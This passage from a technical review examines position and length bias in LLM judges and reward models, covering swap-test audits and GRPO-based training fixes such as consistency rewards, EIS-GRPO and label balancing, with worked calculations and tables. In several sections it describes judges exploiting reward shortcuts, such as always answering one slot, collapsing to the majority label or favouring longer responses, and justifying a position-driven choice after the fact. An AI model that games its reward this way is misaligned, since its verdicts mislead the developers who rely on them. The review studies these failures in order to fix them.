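The broader audits mostly cover general models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, showed judges 500 human-labelled pairs with the better response first, then swapped the order and measured how often correct verdicts became wrong. The rate was 52.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 45.8% for Qwen3-8B and 25.4% for Kimi-K2-Instruct, but only 7.9% to 9.6% for DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four models fine-tuned as judges ranged from 15.1% (Selene-1-Mini) to 31.5% (JudgeLM-7B). Judges that output only a number for each response have no position score because they process each response separately. The audit includes neither JudgeLRM nor RM-R1.

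A judge that guessed at random would score about 50% on this measure, and one that always answered A would score 100%. The measure barely detects a preference for the second slot, because a judge with that preference gets few pairs right at first and still gets most of those right after the swap. RISE-Judge-7B would score under 4% on the Lean proofs, although swapping the order changes its verdict on 28% of them.

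In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 general models on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with human judgments, and measured how far each model's share of A verdicts was from one half. They report only the size of the gap, not whether a model favored A or B. Qwen 3 8B had the largest gap, at 19.2 percentage points, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 12.5. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of 0.4 points, but GPT-5.4 had one of 8.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 one of 9.4. The researchers had predicted that three reasoning models would stay below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

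Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave almost the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test unchanged. That doesn't show whether a flip was a guess, though, because the researchers ran every model at temperature 0, where a model tends to repeat even an arbitrary verdict.

A judge's preference for one slot also depends on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) examines how three models' verdicts changed when the order was swapped on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders in 794 of its 908 order-dependent pairs and the first slot in both orders in one. For GPT-4o-mini the counts were 273 and 27, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had far fewer such pairs, they were 68 and 38. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5's share of A verdicts was only 4.1 percentage points from one half.

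Claude Opus 4.6 shows almost no lean toward either position on MT-Bench, but its choices often changed with presentation order in *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and edited each to introduce one methodological flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. The judge sees the original and the edited version and has to pick the sounder design. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of the 1,858 pairs. It therefore flipped, choosing a different design when the order was reversed, on roughly 46% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9%. The flip rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers had removed pairs that some of the models solved in both orders.

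Ebadian and colleagues count Claude Opus 4.6 among the models with the most visible position bias, although these totals don't show it. A noisy judge with no position preference that was right 66% of the time independently in each order would be right in both orders on 44% of pairs. The bias shows in which order models judged correctly. When they got only one order right, it was often the one with the original design first.

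Ebadian and colleagues also tested whether these one-sided successes were lucky guesses. Claude Opus 4.7 compared the rationale for each correct verdict with a description of the planted flaw and found that Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence against guessing, but it is weaker than it looks. The two designs differ in little else, so a judge that chose the first slot and then looked for a justification would probably mention the same edit. In one of their examples, which fits this explanation, a model shown the original first wrote that the tampered design's exclusion of certain failures "raises a red flag", but it praised the same exclusion when the order was reversed.

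### Why an audit cannot identify the cause

Qwen 3 8B, a general model rather than a specialised judge, had the strongest slot preference in one audit and the second-highest error rate after swapping in another. A judge built on such a model could inherit that preference. Xu, Liu and colleagues did not test the base model of the Reward Reasoning Model judge, so the judge's 46-point gap may come from the base model or from training.

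J4R's audit includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that JudgeLRM-7B started from. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a consistency of 57.8%, against 54.3% for JudgeLRM-7B, but the format failures make the comparison unusable. Comparing RM-R1 with CompassJudger would not isolate the effect of training method, because the two also differ in data, starting model and prompt. The testing software also affects the results. On JudgeBench, Xu, Zhou and colleagues got a consistent accuracy of 34.4% for CompassJudger-7B with the benchmark's own scripts and 45.7% with their own implementation.

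## Training experiments against order dependence

Unlike the audits, J1 and J4R report swap-test results for the same model before and after training. They also compare several trained versions that differ mainly in how they handle order.

### What plain training changed

Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their 22,000 pairs, showing each pair in one random order and giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. They tested the model on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs of responses to questions with checkable answers. They also trained one version on both orders of every pair, and another that was rewarded only when it judged both orders correctly. The table gives percentages, and "Accuracy" is the mean over the two orders, calculated from the published figures.

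| 8B judge | PPE: accuracy | PPE: right twice | PPE: flipped | JudgeBench: accuracy | JudgeBench: right twice | JudgeBench: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 54.9 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| One random order | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 53.9 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 57.3 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Reward for both orders right | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.5 | 45.4 | 26.0 |

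Plain verdict-match training on one random order cut the flip rate from 44.1% to 36.7% on PPE Correctness and from 37.4% to 32.9% on JudgeBench. Xu and colleagues got a similar result when they started from CompassJudger-7B and trained it using ordinary GRPO, with labels split evenly between A and B and each pair shown in only one order. Consistency rose from 68.9% to 73.4% on JudgeBench and from 68.6% to 75.5% on their own ReasoningJudgeBench.

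In both experiments, training reduced order dependence but left most of it in place. This is the third possibility set out at the start, in which reinforcement learning fails to remove a shortcut the model already had. Before training, both models flipped on roughly a third of pairs or more, so neither experiment can show whether training would create order dependence in a model without it.

The JudgeBench results also show which way the flips went. The benchmark has 350 pairs, so the published percentages convert back into whole numbers of pairs:

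| 8B judge | Right twice | Right only in the original order | Right only in the swapped order | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 113 | 123 | 35 | 79 |
| One random order | 128 | 41 | 80 | 101 |
| Both orders | 147 | 74 | 33 | 96 |
| Reward for both orders right | 159 | 24 | 67 | 100 |

(For the Llama model the two middle columns add up to 45% of pairs, more than its flip rate of 37.4%. Presumably some of its outputs contained no readable verdict, which would count as wrong without counting as a flip.)

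Each of the four J1 judges favors one slot on the pairs where its verdict changes with the order, so J4R's explanation that inconsistent judges guess at random doesn't fit them on this benchmark. A judge that guessed on those pairs would be right about equally often in each order, but even the last judge splits 24 to 67, far more uneven than coin flips would be likely to produce on 91 pairs.

The favored slot changes from row to row. If Whitehouse and colleagues used the same original order throughout, Llama and the judge trained on both orders favor one slot, and the other two judges favor the other. This is roughly what balanced labels should produce, since they neither create a preference for a slot nor correct an existing one.

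### Both orders as separate examples

The simplest countermeasure after balancing is duplication, which includes every pair in training twice, once in each order. This balances the labels exactly and ensures that the judge is trained on each pair in whichever order is harder for it.

In J1, duplication made almost no difference on the larger benchmark, PPE Correctness, where the flip rate was 36.7% with one order and 36.8% with both. On JudgeBench it fell from 32.9% to 27.7%, a difference of 18 pairs. Xu and colleagues had better results when they used 32 rollouts per input both with and without duplication. Duplication raised consistency from 73.4% to 77.7% on JudgeBench and from 75.5% to 78.0% on ReasoningJudgeBench, but it also doubled the training time. When they halved the rollouts to offset this, consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench was 71.6%, lower than with balanced labels alone.

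A plausible reason for the weak effect is that GRPO still treats the two orders as unrelated inputs. It puts each order in its own group and compares a rollout only with others in that group. A judge that always answers A therefore gets no update, however many copies of the pair the training set contains.

### A reward for being right in both orders

J1's consistency reward goes to a rollout only if the judge is right in both orders of a pair. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders in the same batch and sample five rollouts for each, but they do not specify how they match rollouts from one order with rollouts from the other.

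Suppose rollouts from the two response orders are matched one to one, and the judge answers A in 90% of rollouts whatever the responses contain. In the first order, the better response comes first.

1. In the first order, A is correct. An A verdict earns the reward only if its partner in the second order answers B, which happens 10% of the time.
2. In the second order, B is correct. A B verdict earns the reward only if its partner in the first order answers A, which happens 90% of the time.
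3. Averaged over the two orders, an A verdict earns 0.05 and a B verdict earns 0.45. Under the plain reward, both would earn 0.5.

Unlike the plain reward, this reward therefore pushes a judge that favours one verdict back towards the other. But a matched pair of rollouts succeeds only 9% of the time here, so in 62% of cases none of the five pairs earns a reward and there is no update. A judge that always answers A never earns the reward, so training does not change it.

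On PPE Correctness, the reward reduced how often the judge's verdict flipped when the answers were swapped, from 36.8% to 28.7% of pairs. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. With 12,700 pairs, sampling error is about half a point, so the choice of test pairs cannot explain these changes. The judge became more consistent but not more accurate, as its accuracy fell slightly in each order, from 59.2% to 58.4% in one and from 58.4% to 58.2% in the other. The share of pairs it got right in neither order rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, a larger increase than in the share it got right in both.

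EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same 22,000 pairs, is an extreme case of the same pattern. Its developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one of two given outputs. EvalPlanner flips on only 25.7% of PPE Correctness pairs, fewer than any pairwise 8B version of J1, but its mean accuracy is 52.7%, below the untrained Llama model's.

The JudgeBench gain from the consistency reward is much less certain. Consistent accuracy rose from 42.0% to 45.4%, a gain of 12 pairs, and flips fell by 6 pairs. The standard error of a single score near 42% is 2.6 points. Whitehouse and colleagues report no repeated training runs, but their other experiments show roughly how far scores move for unrelated reasons. Consistent accuracy was 40.3% with an added reward for correct format, 42.9% without the KL penalty, 44.3% with a different prompt and 44.9% with a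 negative reward for wrong verdicts. None of these changes concerns response order, yet the scores span 4.6 points, more than the 3.4-point gain from the consistency reward.

Whitehouse and colleagues' main results for J1-8B, 59.2% on PPE Correctness and 42.0% on JudgeBench, come from the version trained on both orders with the plain reward. They report the version with the consistency reward only in the position experiment, so its scores on RewardBench and the other benchmarks are unknown. For the larger J1-70B, that experiment includes only the version trained on both orders. Its verdict flips with the order on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs and 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs.

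### Comparing rollouts across orders

Xu and colleagues changed the advantage instead of the reward. Their method is Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), named for the idea that both orders of a pair are the same problem in different presentations. For each pair the judge produces 16 rollouts in each order. The advantage of a rollout with reward R is then a sum of two terms:

A = (R − m₃₂)/s₃₂ + (R − m₁₆)/s₁₆

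The first term is the joint advantage, which uses the mean and standard deviation of all 32 rollouts. The second is the local advantage, which uses only the 16 from the same order. For a judge that always answers A, the calculation runs as follows:

1. With the better response first, all 16 rollouts are correct and earn 1. With the better response second, all 16 are wrong and earn 0.
2. Within each order the rewards are identical, so every local advantage is zero. Ordinary GRPO on duplicated data would stop here.
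3. Over all 32 rollouts the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5. The joint advantage is +1 for every rollout in the first order and −1 for every rollout in the second.

J4R's format reward adds the same amount to every well-formed output and doesn't change any of this. The update now makes the judge more likely to choose A where A is right and less likely to choose it where A is wrong.

Training with swapped responses works only if the update uses the probability of each rollout given the order in which the judge actually saw the pair. Xu and colleagues contrast this with NoisyRollout, a method for vision-language models that samples outputs from altered inputs but updates the model as if they had all come from the original. Doing the same with swapped responses would be harmful, because it would reinforce a correct "B" from the swapped order as an answer to the original order, where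 "B" is wrong.

A nearly certain judge would also change slowly, even with signals of +1 and −1, because each rollout's effect at the verdict token is proportional to the probability of the alternatives. A judge that answers A with 99% probability moves at about a tenth the rate of one that answers A with 90% probability. EIS-GRPO still gives a stuck judge some signal, whereas ordinary GRPO gives none.

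Xu and colleagues compared the full method with four other training runs, all starting from CompassJudger-7B. The single-order accuracy in the table is calculated as the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders plus half the share where the verdict changes with the order, assuming every output has a readable verdict.

| Training | JudgeBench: right twice | Consistency | Single-order accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench: right twice | Consistency | Single-order accuracy |
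|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting judge) | 49.1 | 68.9 | 64.7 | 37.7 | 68.6 | 53.4 |
| Balanced labels, 32 rollouts | 52.0 | 73.4 | 65.3 | 41.3 | 75.5 | 53.6 |
| Both orders, 16 rollouts each | 51.1 | 76.0 | 63.1 | 38.8 | 71.6 | 53.0 |
| Both orders, 32 rollouts each | 51.7 | 77.7 | 62.9 | 42.0 | 78.0 | 53.0 |
| Joint advantage only | 49.1 | 69.4 | 64.4 | 38.0 | 68.6 | 53.7 |
| EIS-GRPO (both terms) | 56.9 | 81.1 | 66.3 | 45.0 | 80.5 | 54.8 |

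The fairest test of the joint advantage compares EIS-GRPO with a run on duplicated data that also samples 16 rollouts for each order. The two runs make the same number of updates and differ mainly in whether the program compares rollouts across orders. EIS-GRPO's consistency is 5.1 points higher on JudgeBench and 8.9 points higher on ReasoningJudgeBench. The second gap is several times its sampling error, since ReasoningJudgeBench has 1,483 pairs.

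EIS-GRPO leads duplication in consistency by 3.4 points (12 pairs) on JudgeBench and 2.6 points on ReasoningJudgeBench, even when duplication gets twice the training time. The gaps are close to sampling error, though they favor EIS-GRPO on both benchmarks. Xu and colleagues, too, report only one training run for each method.

Their experiment with group size gives reason for caution about single runs. On ReasoningJudgeBench, EIS-GRPO reached a consistency of 74.9% with 16 rollouts in total, 72.5% with 24, 80.5% with 32 and 80.0% with 64. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method needs enough rollouts for a strong contrast between the orders. They may be right, but a benefit from larger groups would probably appear gradually, and here the score fell between 16 and 24 rollouts and then rose by 8 points at 32. With 16 rollouts, EIS-GRPO was no better than ordinary GRPO with balanced labels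 and 32 rollouts.

Single-order accuracy barely changed. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the full method raised it from 53.4% to 54.8%. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 7.4 points, but the share judged incorrectly in both also rose, by 4.6 points, from 30.9% to 35.5%. As with J1's consistency reward, training mostly turned verdicts that flipped with the order into consistent ones, a little over half of them correct. A developer who shows the judge each pair once would gain little accuracy, though the verdict would depend less on the order.

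The gain is larger when the starting model is weaker. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EIS-GRPO raised consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench from 57.8% to 73.6% and consistent accuracy from 30.2% to 41.6%, which implies that single-order accuracy rose by about 3.5 points. EIS-GRPO also lowered CompassJudger-7B's accuracy on HHH, the helpfulness and safety benchmark, from 83.3% to 77.8%.

Xu and colleagues also tried imitation and DPO on the same pairs, with balanced labels and rationales written by Llama-3.1-70B. Imitation lowered consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench from 68.6% to 57.1%, and DPO left it almost unchanged at 69.7%. Balanced labels alone evidently do not prevent order dependence under every training method.

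### Why the joint advantage fails alone

EIS-GRPO can correct a judge that always answers A because of its joint term, yet the run that used only this term ended almost exactly where it began. Xu and colleagues explain the failure with a hypothetical example. In one order the judge does well, with 12 rollouts receiving a reward of 1.5 and 4 receiving 1.0. In the other order it does badly, with 4 rollouts receiving 1.0 and 12 receiving 0.

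| Rollouts | Local advantage | Joint advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong order, reward 1.5 | +0.58 | +1.04 | +1.62 |
| Strong order, reward 1.0 | −1.73 | +0.28 | −1.45 |
| Weak order, reward 1.0 | +1.73 | +0.28 | +2.02 |
| Weak order, reward 0 | −0.58 | −1.23 | −1.81 |

The judge most needs to learn from the four best rollouts in the weak order, but the joint advantage gives them only +0.28 because the strong order raises the overall mean. It also gives +0.28 to the four worst rollouts in the strong order. Adding the local term corrects both advantages.

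The problem is milder under J4R's actual reward than in the example. A well-formed output earns either 1.5 or 0.5, so a correct verdict always scores above the overall mean and a wrong one below it. The joint advantage therefore always has the right sign, though its size can be wrong. If 15 of 16 rollouts are right in one order and 1 of 16 in the other, the only correct rollout in the weaker order gets +1 from the joint term and +3.87 from the local one.

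After training with the joint advantage alone, the judge was right in both orders on 172 JudgeBench pairs, the same number as before, and its consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench was still 68.6%. Weak updates could explain this. The judge seems to have learned very little, rather than something harmful, but it is hard to be sure from one run.

### Scoring responses one at a time

Pointwise judging removes order from the input. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs, and it scores each response from 0 to 10.

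The pointwise J1-8B was right on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs and tied on 9.4%, while the best pairwise version was right in both orders on 43.9%. Whitehouse and colleagues correctly conclude that the pointwise judge does better under the stricter measure, but the measure favors it, because a pairwise judge has to be right twice on each pair and a pointwise judge only once. To make the two comparable, the last column below gives the mean single-order accuracy for pairwise judges and counts each tie as half right for pointwise ones.

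| Judge | PPE: right (twice, if pairwise) | PPE: flipped or tied | PPE: comparable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-8B pairwise, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 58.8 |
| J1-8B pairwise, reward for both orders right | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 |
| J1-8B pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 |
| J1-70B pairwise, both orders | 61.2 | 21.9 | 72.6 |
| J1-70B pointwise | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 |

On this basis the two judges perform almost equally well. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge is about 3 points ahead at 8 billion parameters and about 2 points behind at 70 billion. Pointwise judging necessarily eliminates flips, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling a good response from a bad one.

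Ties can substantially lower accuracy on less clear-cut material. On PPE Preference, a set of human choices between chatbot responses, the pointwise J1-70B was right on only 50.6% of pairs, while the pairwise version was right on 66.3%. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 sampled scores for each response, the pointwise judge reached 65.1%, and its accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 65.0% to 74.8%. Averaging makes exact ties rare but requires 32 times as many samples.

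### Rewarding agreement

*ConsistRM*, from researchers at Baidu, rewards a judge for giving consistent verdicts on the same input. It replaces the human label with a pseudo-label built from those verdicts. The method codes a preference for the first response as −1 and for the second as +1. It then adds the average verdict in the current group of eight rollouts to the average of the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds, and takes the sign of the sum. A rollout earns +1 if it matches the pseudo-label and −1 if it does not. Correctly judged rollouts whose rationales most resemble the others in the group earn another 0.1.

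This reward doesn't compare the two orders, and it could make a slot preference worse. If a judge answers A in 90% of rollouts regardless of content, the majority of eight, which serves as the pseudo-label, will be A more than 99% of the time, and training will reinforce A in both orders. The method depends on a starting model whose majority verdict is usually right. Qwen3-4B meets that condition, since its pseudo-labels matched the human labels on 80% of pairs at the start and on 91.5% after 320 steps.

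The results are better than the mechanism would suggest. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B before training, after plain verdict-match training on HelpSteer3, and after ConsistRM. The third column is calculated by assuming that accuracy is about the same in each order.

| Qwen3-4B | RewardBench: right in one order | RewardBench: right twice | RewardBench: right in only one of the two orders | JudgeBench: right twice |
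|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.6 | 69.7 | about 18 | 50.0 |
| Plain verdict-match training | 80.0 | 71.4 | about 17 | 51.1 |
| ConsistRM | 80.3 | 74.2 | about 12 | 56.1 |

Plain training barely changed order dependence, a smaller effect than it had in J1 or J4R. ConsistRM reduced order dependence by about a third on RewardBench, again with almost no change in accuracy when each pair was judged in only one order. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so the reduction is probably not sampling error.

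It is less clear which part of ConsistRM produced the improvement. With pseudo-labels alone, the JudgeBench score was 52.0%, and most of the rise to 56.1% came from adding a small reward for similar rationales. When the researchers extended that reward to the least similar half of the rationales, the score dropped to 50.6%. On Qwen3-8B, using the group's majority verdict as the label gave 56.8%, almost the same as ConsistRM's 56.9%. The claim that the method needs no human labels also needs qualifying, because the researchers used human labels to choose the training pairs, removing every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label.

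In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a judge in three stages. In the first, the judge learns to imitate judgments that follow a written rubric. The second uses DPO and aims to reduce bias. They build variants of the same evaluation that differ in answer order, length or formatting, and train the judge to prefer a judgment that ignores these changes over one that is swayed by them. Only the third stage uses GRPO, rewarding the judge when its pointwise scores agree with its pairwise verdicts on the same responses.

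This agreement reward could indirectly discourage a preference for one answer position. Pointwise scores don't depend on order, so a judge that always answers A would contradict its own scores in one of the two orders. Yang and colleagues report that agreement between pointwise and pairwise judgments rose from 60.6% for the starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to 65.5%, so more than a third of cases still conflict.

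Their main experiments measure agreement with reference labels and between the two modes, but do not include a swap test. Removing the DPO stage lowered agreement with the labels by 1.1 to 3.4 points across three test sets, and removing the GRPO stage lowered it by 2.0 to 2.7 points. Each stage therefore improves accuracy, but the experiments don't show how much either one affects order dependence. The DPO stage also covers length, formatting and other features, so even its effect on accuracy can't be attributed to the part that addresses order.

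### Shortcuts that survive a swap

All of these methods either act on differences between the two orders or remove order from the input. They don't correct a judge that picks the longer response, because it makes the same choice in both orders. Under EIS-GRPO, if the judge picks the longer response in all 32 rollouts, all 32 earn the same reward, so both the joint and the local advantage are zero. A pointwise judge can still give longer responses higher scores, and a judge that prefers the longer response in both modes still earns FairJudge's agreement reward.

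Training against order dependence could even favor a length rule more strongly, because J1's consistency reward increases that rule's advantage over random guessing. When favoring one position no longer helps the judge on difficult pairs, training can push it toward another cue.

The rise in pairs judged wrong in both orders, in both J1 and J4R, is consistent with that. It would also be consistent with the judges evaluating the responses without a shortcut and getting more of them consistently wrong. Neither paper breaks down its results by length. The pairs in ReasoningJudgeBench differ as little as possible in length, which makes the benchmark a hard test of reasoning but poorly suited to detecting a length shortcut.

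## Label imbalance and response length

A developer can balance the labels A and B exactly by including each pair in both orders. This doesn't help when a judge scores single items as "correct" or "incorrect". If most of the training labels are "correct", the judge can earn a high reward by giving that verdict every time. Using both orders doesn't help with length either, because moving a response doesn't change its length.

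### A judge of single reasoning steps

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, trained a judge that reads a mathematics problem, the solution so far and the next step. It writes a rationale and ends with "Positive" if the step is free of mistakes or "Negative" if it is not. It earns the verdict-match reward of 1 or 0 under GRPO. The labels come from an automatic procedure:

1. A language model writes a solution divided into self-contained steps.
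2. From the end of each step, the model completes the solution 16 times, and a program records the share of completions that reach the right final answer.
3. The program converts these shares into labels.

The simplest rule labels a step correct if at least one of the 16 completions succeeds. This is lenient, because a model that has just made a mistake may still recover once in 16 attempts. A stricter rule labels a step correct only if the success rate after it is more than 80% of the rate before it. For solutions by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the simplest rule labelled 70.2% of steps correct and the stricter rule labelled 56.5% correct.

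Early training runs on such unbalanced labels degenerated, because the judge could score well by answering "correct" in most cases. The earlier calculation for A verdicts applies here too. If the judge has no other information and a share s of its rollouts answer "correct", those rollouts get an average advantage of 0.40 × √((1−s)/s) under the lenient rule and 0.13 × √((1−s)/s) under the strict one. The advantage under the strict rule is about a third as large, but it still favours "correct".

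Xiong and colleagues therefore dropped samples with the more common label until both labels were equally frequent. This discards 40% of the data if 70.2% of labels are "correct" and 13% if 56.5% are. They tested the effect on a 7-billion-parameter judge with labels from the relative rule, using ProcessBench, a set of about 3,500 solutions in which the judge must find the first wrong step. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on solutions with a right final answer and its accuracy on solutions with a wrong one. For the same average accuracy, the score is lower when the two accuracies are unequal. For example, 90% and 30% give a score of 45, while 60% and 60% give 60.

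| 7B judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.6 | 67.2 | 52.3 | 49.8 | 60.5 |
| Without balancing | 58.8 | 54.8 | 41.0 | 36.9 | 47.9 |
| Without a rationale | 58.7 | 49.4 | 40.8 | 42.7 | 47.9 |

Leaving out the balancing lowered performance by 12.6 points, as much as training the judge to give its verdict without a rationale did. The judge trained without rationales got worse at recognising both correct and incorrect steps, while the one trained without balancing got much better at recognising correct steps but lost most of its ability to find errors.

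The balanced and unbalanced runs differ only in the balancing, so the imbalance probably caused the loss, although Xiong and colleagues report only one run of each. The amount of imbalance needed to cause it is less clear. The 56.5% figure they give when describing the ablation comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's data. The 7-billion-parameter model used a threshold of 70% instead of 80%, which by itself would label more steps correct. They also don't report how often the model answered "correct" before reinforcement learning, so training may have created the bias toward that answer or strengthened an existing one.

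They also used small groups of four rollouts per input. If a judge answers "correct" in 90% of rollouts, all four verdicts agree in 66% of groups, and those groups produce no update. In Xiong and colleagues' early experiments, outputs quickly became less varied until all four verdicts agreed, and progress stopped after about 200 steps. They responded by letting a token's probability rise by up to 28% per update, instead of 20%, before the limit applies, and the judge reached a higher reward.

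With the lenient labels, the judge trained on balanced data was only slightly better than a simple classifier at labelling held-out steps. Xiong and colleagues suspect this is because balancing removed so many "correct" samples, which made the training data unlike the test data, where "correct" is still the more common label.

### The same collapse in text classification

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer look at this failure, although the model it studies is a classifier of long documents, not a judge. The model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, writes a rationale and then a label, and earns +1 if the label is right and −1 if it is wrong. The datasets cover legal contracts, acceptance decisions on conference papers, and MIMIC, a collection of hospital records from which the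 model predicts whether a discharged patient will be readmitted.

Before reinforcement learning, eight rollouts were sampled for each training example. On the conference papers, all eight were right for 69.5% of examples and all eight were wrong for 8.6%. Only the remaining 21.9% could produce an update. The proposed method, Balanced Dynamic GRPO (BD-GRPO), draws more candidates from each class than it needs, runs the rollouts, discards groups in which all rewards are equal, and fills each class's quota from those that remain. If a class runs short, it fills the rest of the quota with random examples from the same class.

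The table gives macro-F1, which averages a score for each class and so drops when a model neglects a rare one.

| Dataset | Rarest class | Before reinforcement learning | BD-GRPO | Without balancing | Without discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts (3 classes) | 11% | 0.817 | 0.851 | 0.857 | 0.841 |
| Conference papers | 37% | 0.821 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.817 |
| MIMIC readmission | 22% | 0.620 | 0.652 | 0.586 | 0.645 |

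On MIMIC, the model trained without balancing predicted readmission for only 6% of patients, although 22% were readmitted. Reinforcement learning lowered its score below its starting point. On the other two datasets balancing made no clear difference, even though the contracts dataset has the rarest class of the three. A plausible reason is that the model already classified contracts well, while on MIMIC it was not far above chance. Always guessing the same label has the greatest advantage when sound evaluations are rare. This fits the earlier calculation, but Zhou, Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

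This task is classification, which differs from judging responses. A discharge summary may not contain enough information to predict a readmission, so a model that reads it carefully may score barely higher than one that always gives the more common answer. But a judge that labels single items is trained with the same reward and the same comparison within groups, so it can fail in the same way.

The ordering in BD-GRPO also matters for judges. Zhou, Chen and colleagues found that groups producing no update are unevenly spread across classes, so a model trained on a batch with equal numbers from each class can still learn mostly from one class. In their runs without discarding, the model alternated between over-predicting one class and another. Xiong and colleagues balanced the dataset before training, which equalizes the number of examples in each class but not the number of groups that produce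 updates.

### Why balanced labels leave length untouched

Length predicts preference labels partly because longer responses often cover more of a question and partly because annotators may favor length for its own sake. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, who built the bias audit described earlier, considered length a serious confound, so when they tested for other biases they kept only pairs in which the worse response was at most twice as long as the better one.

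Swapping doesn't change how often a length rule matches the label, so a developer has to balance length directly. The equivalent of Xiong and colleagues' method would be to drop pairs until the longer response is better in half of them and the shorter one in the other half. If the longer response is better in 600 of 1,000 pairs, this would discard 200 pairs and lower the average reward for always choosing the longer response from 0.6 to 0.5.

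A judge may still be able to use length as a shortcut when the longer response wins exactly half of all pairs. Suppose half the pairs are requests for advice, where the longer response wins 80% of the time, and half are mathematics problems, where it wins 20% of the time. Length does not predict the winner across the whole set, but a judge that picks the longer response for advice and the shorter one for mathematics earns an average reward of 0.8. To prevent this, a developer would have to balance length within each kind of question.

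Another option is to train only on pairs of similar length. Training then neither rewards nor penalizes a length rule. If the starting model prefers long responses, it keeps that preference and applies it to pairs of unequal length. Correcting the preference requires pairs in which the longer response is worse.

### Length in finished judges

To test the effect of length, Zhou, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 500 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, making the better response in each pair less wordy and the worse one wordier. They kept the 291 rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human label. The table gives the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting, and the share that became wrong when the better response moved from first to second place.

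| Judge | Length | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 7.9 |
| Selene-1-Mini | 23.9 | 15.1 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Prometheus-7B | 51.2 | 30.8 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 59.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 52.8 |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8 | 15.5 |

A judge that resists position bias can still be biased by length. Auto-J-13B, a model fine-tuned as a judge, is among the steadier judges when the order of the responses changes but the least steady when their length changes. For DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, length was the strongest of the 12 biases in the audit. The audit shows that length bias is common among judges that had no verdict-match training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model for several trained judges, also has this bias.

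The rewriting may slightly exaggerate the weakness. Shortening a good answer to an open question can remove something useful, and the check discarded 42% of the pairs, more than for any other bias. Some of the remaining pairs may still be closer in quality than the originals.

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents M-JudgeBench, a benchmark that contains questions about images. Its length tests include pairs of one short and one long chain of reasoning, only one of which reaches the right answer. Judging from the published percentages, the short chain is right in about 325 pairs and the long chain in about 325 others. A judge that ignored length would do about equally well on both kinds of pair.

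GPT-4.1 was right on 79.4% of pairs when the long response was correct and on 33.5% when the short one was. It therefore picked the longer response 73% of the time, although the prompt included the instruction "Do not prefer longer reasoning by default." Qwen3-VL-4B favored shorter responses and was right on 40.3% of pairs when the long response was correct and 76.9% when the short one was. Two existing judges that write out their reasoning and were trained with reinforcement learning had weaker preferences. R1-Reward picked the longer response 59% of the time, and UnifiedReward-Think picked the shorter one 54% of the time. Unified Reward, an earlier judge in the same family as UnifiedReward-Think, picked the shorter response 51% of the time. This gives little sign that reinforcement learning shifted the preference much, though the two judges may also differ in other ways.

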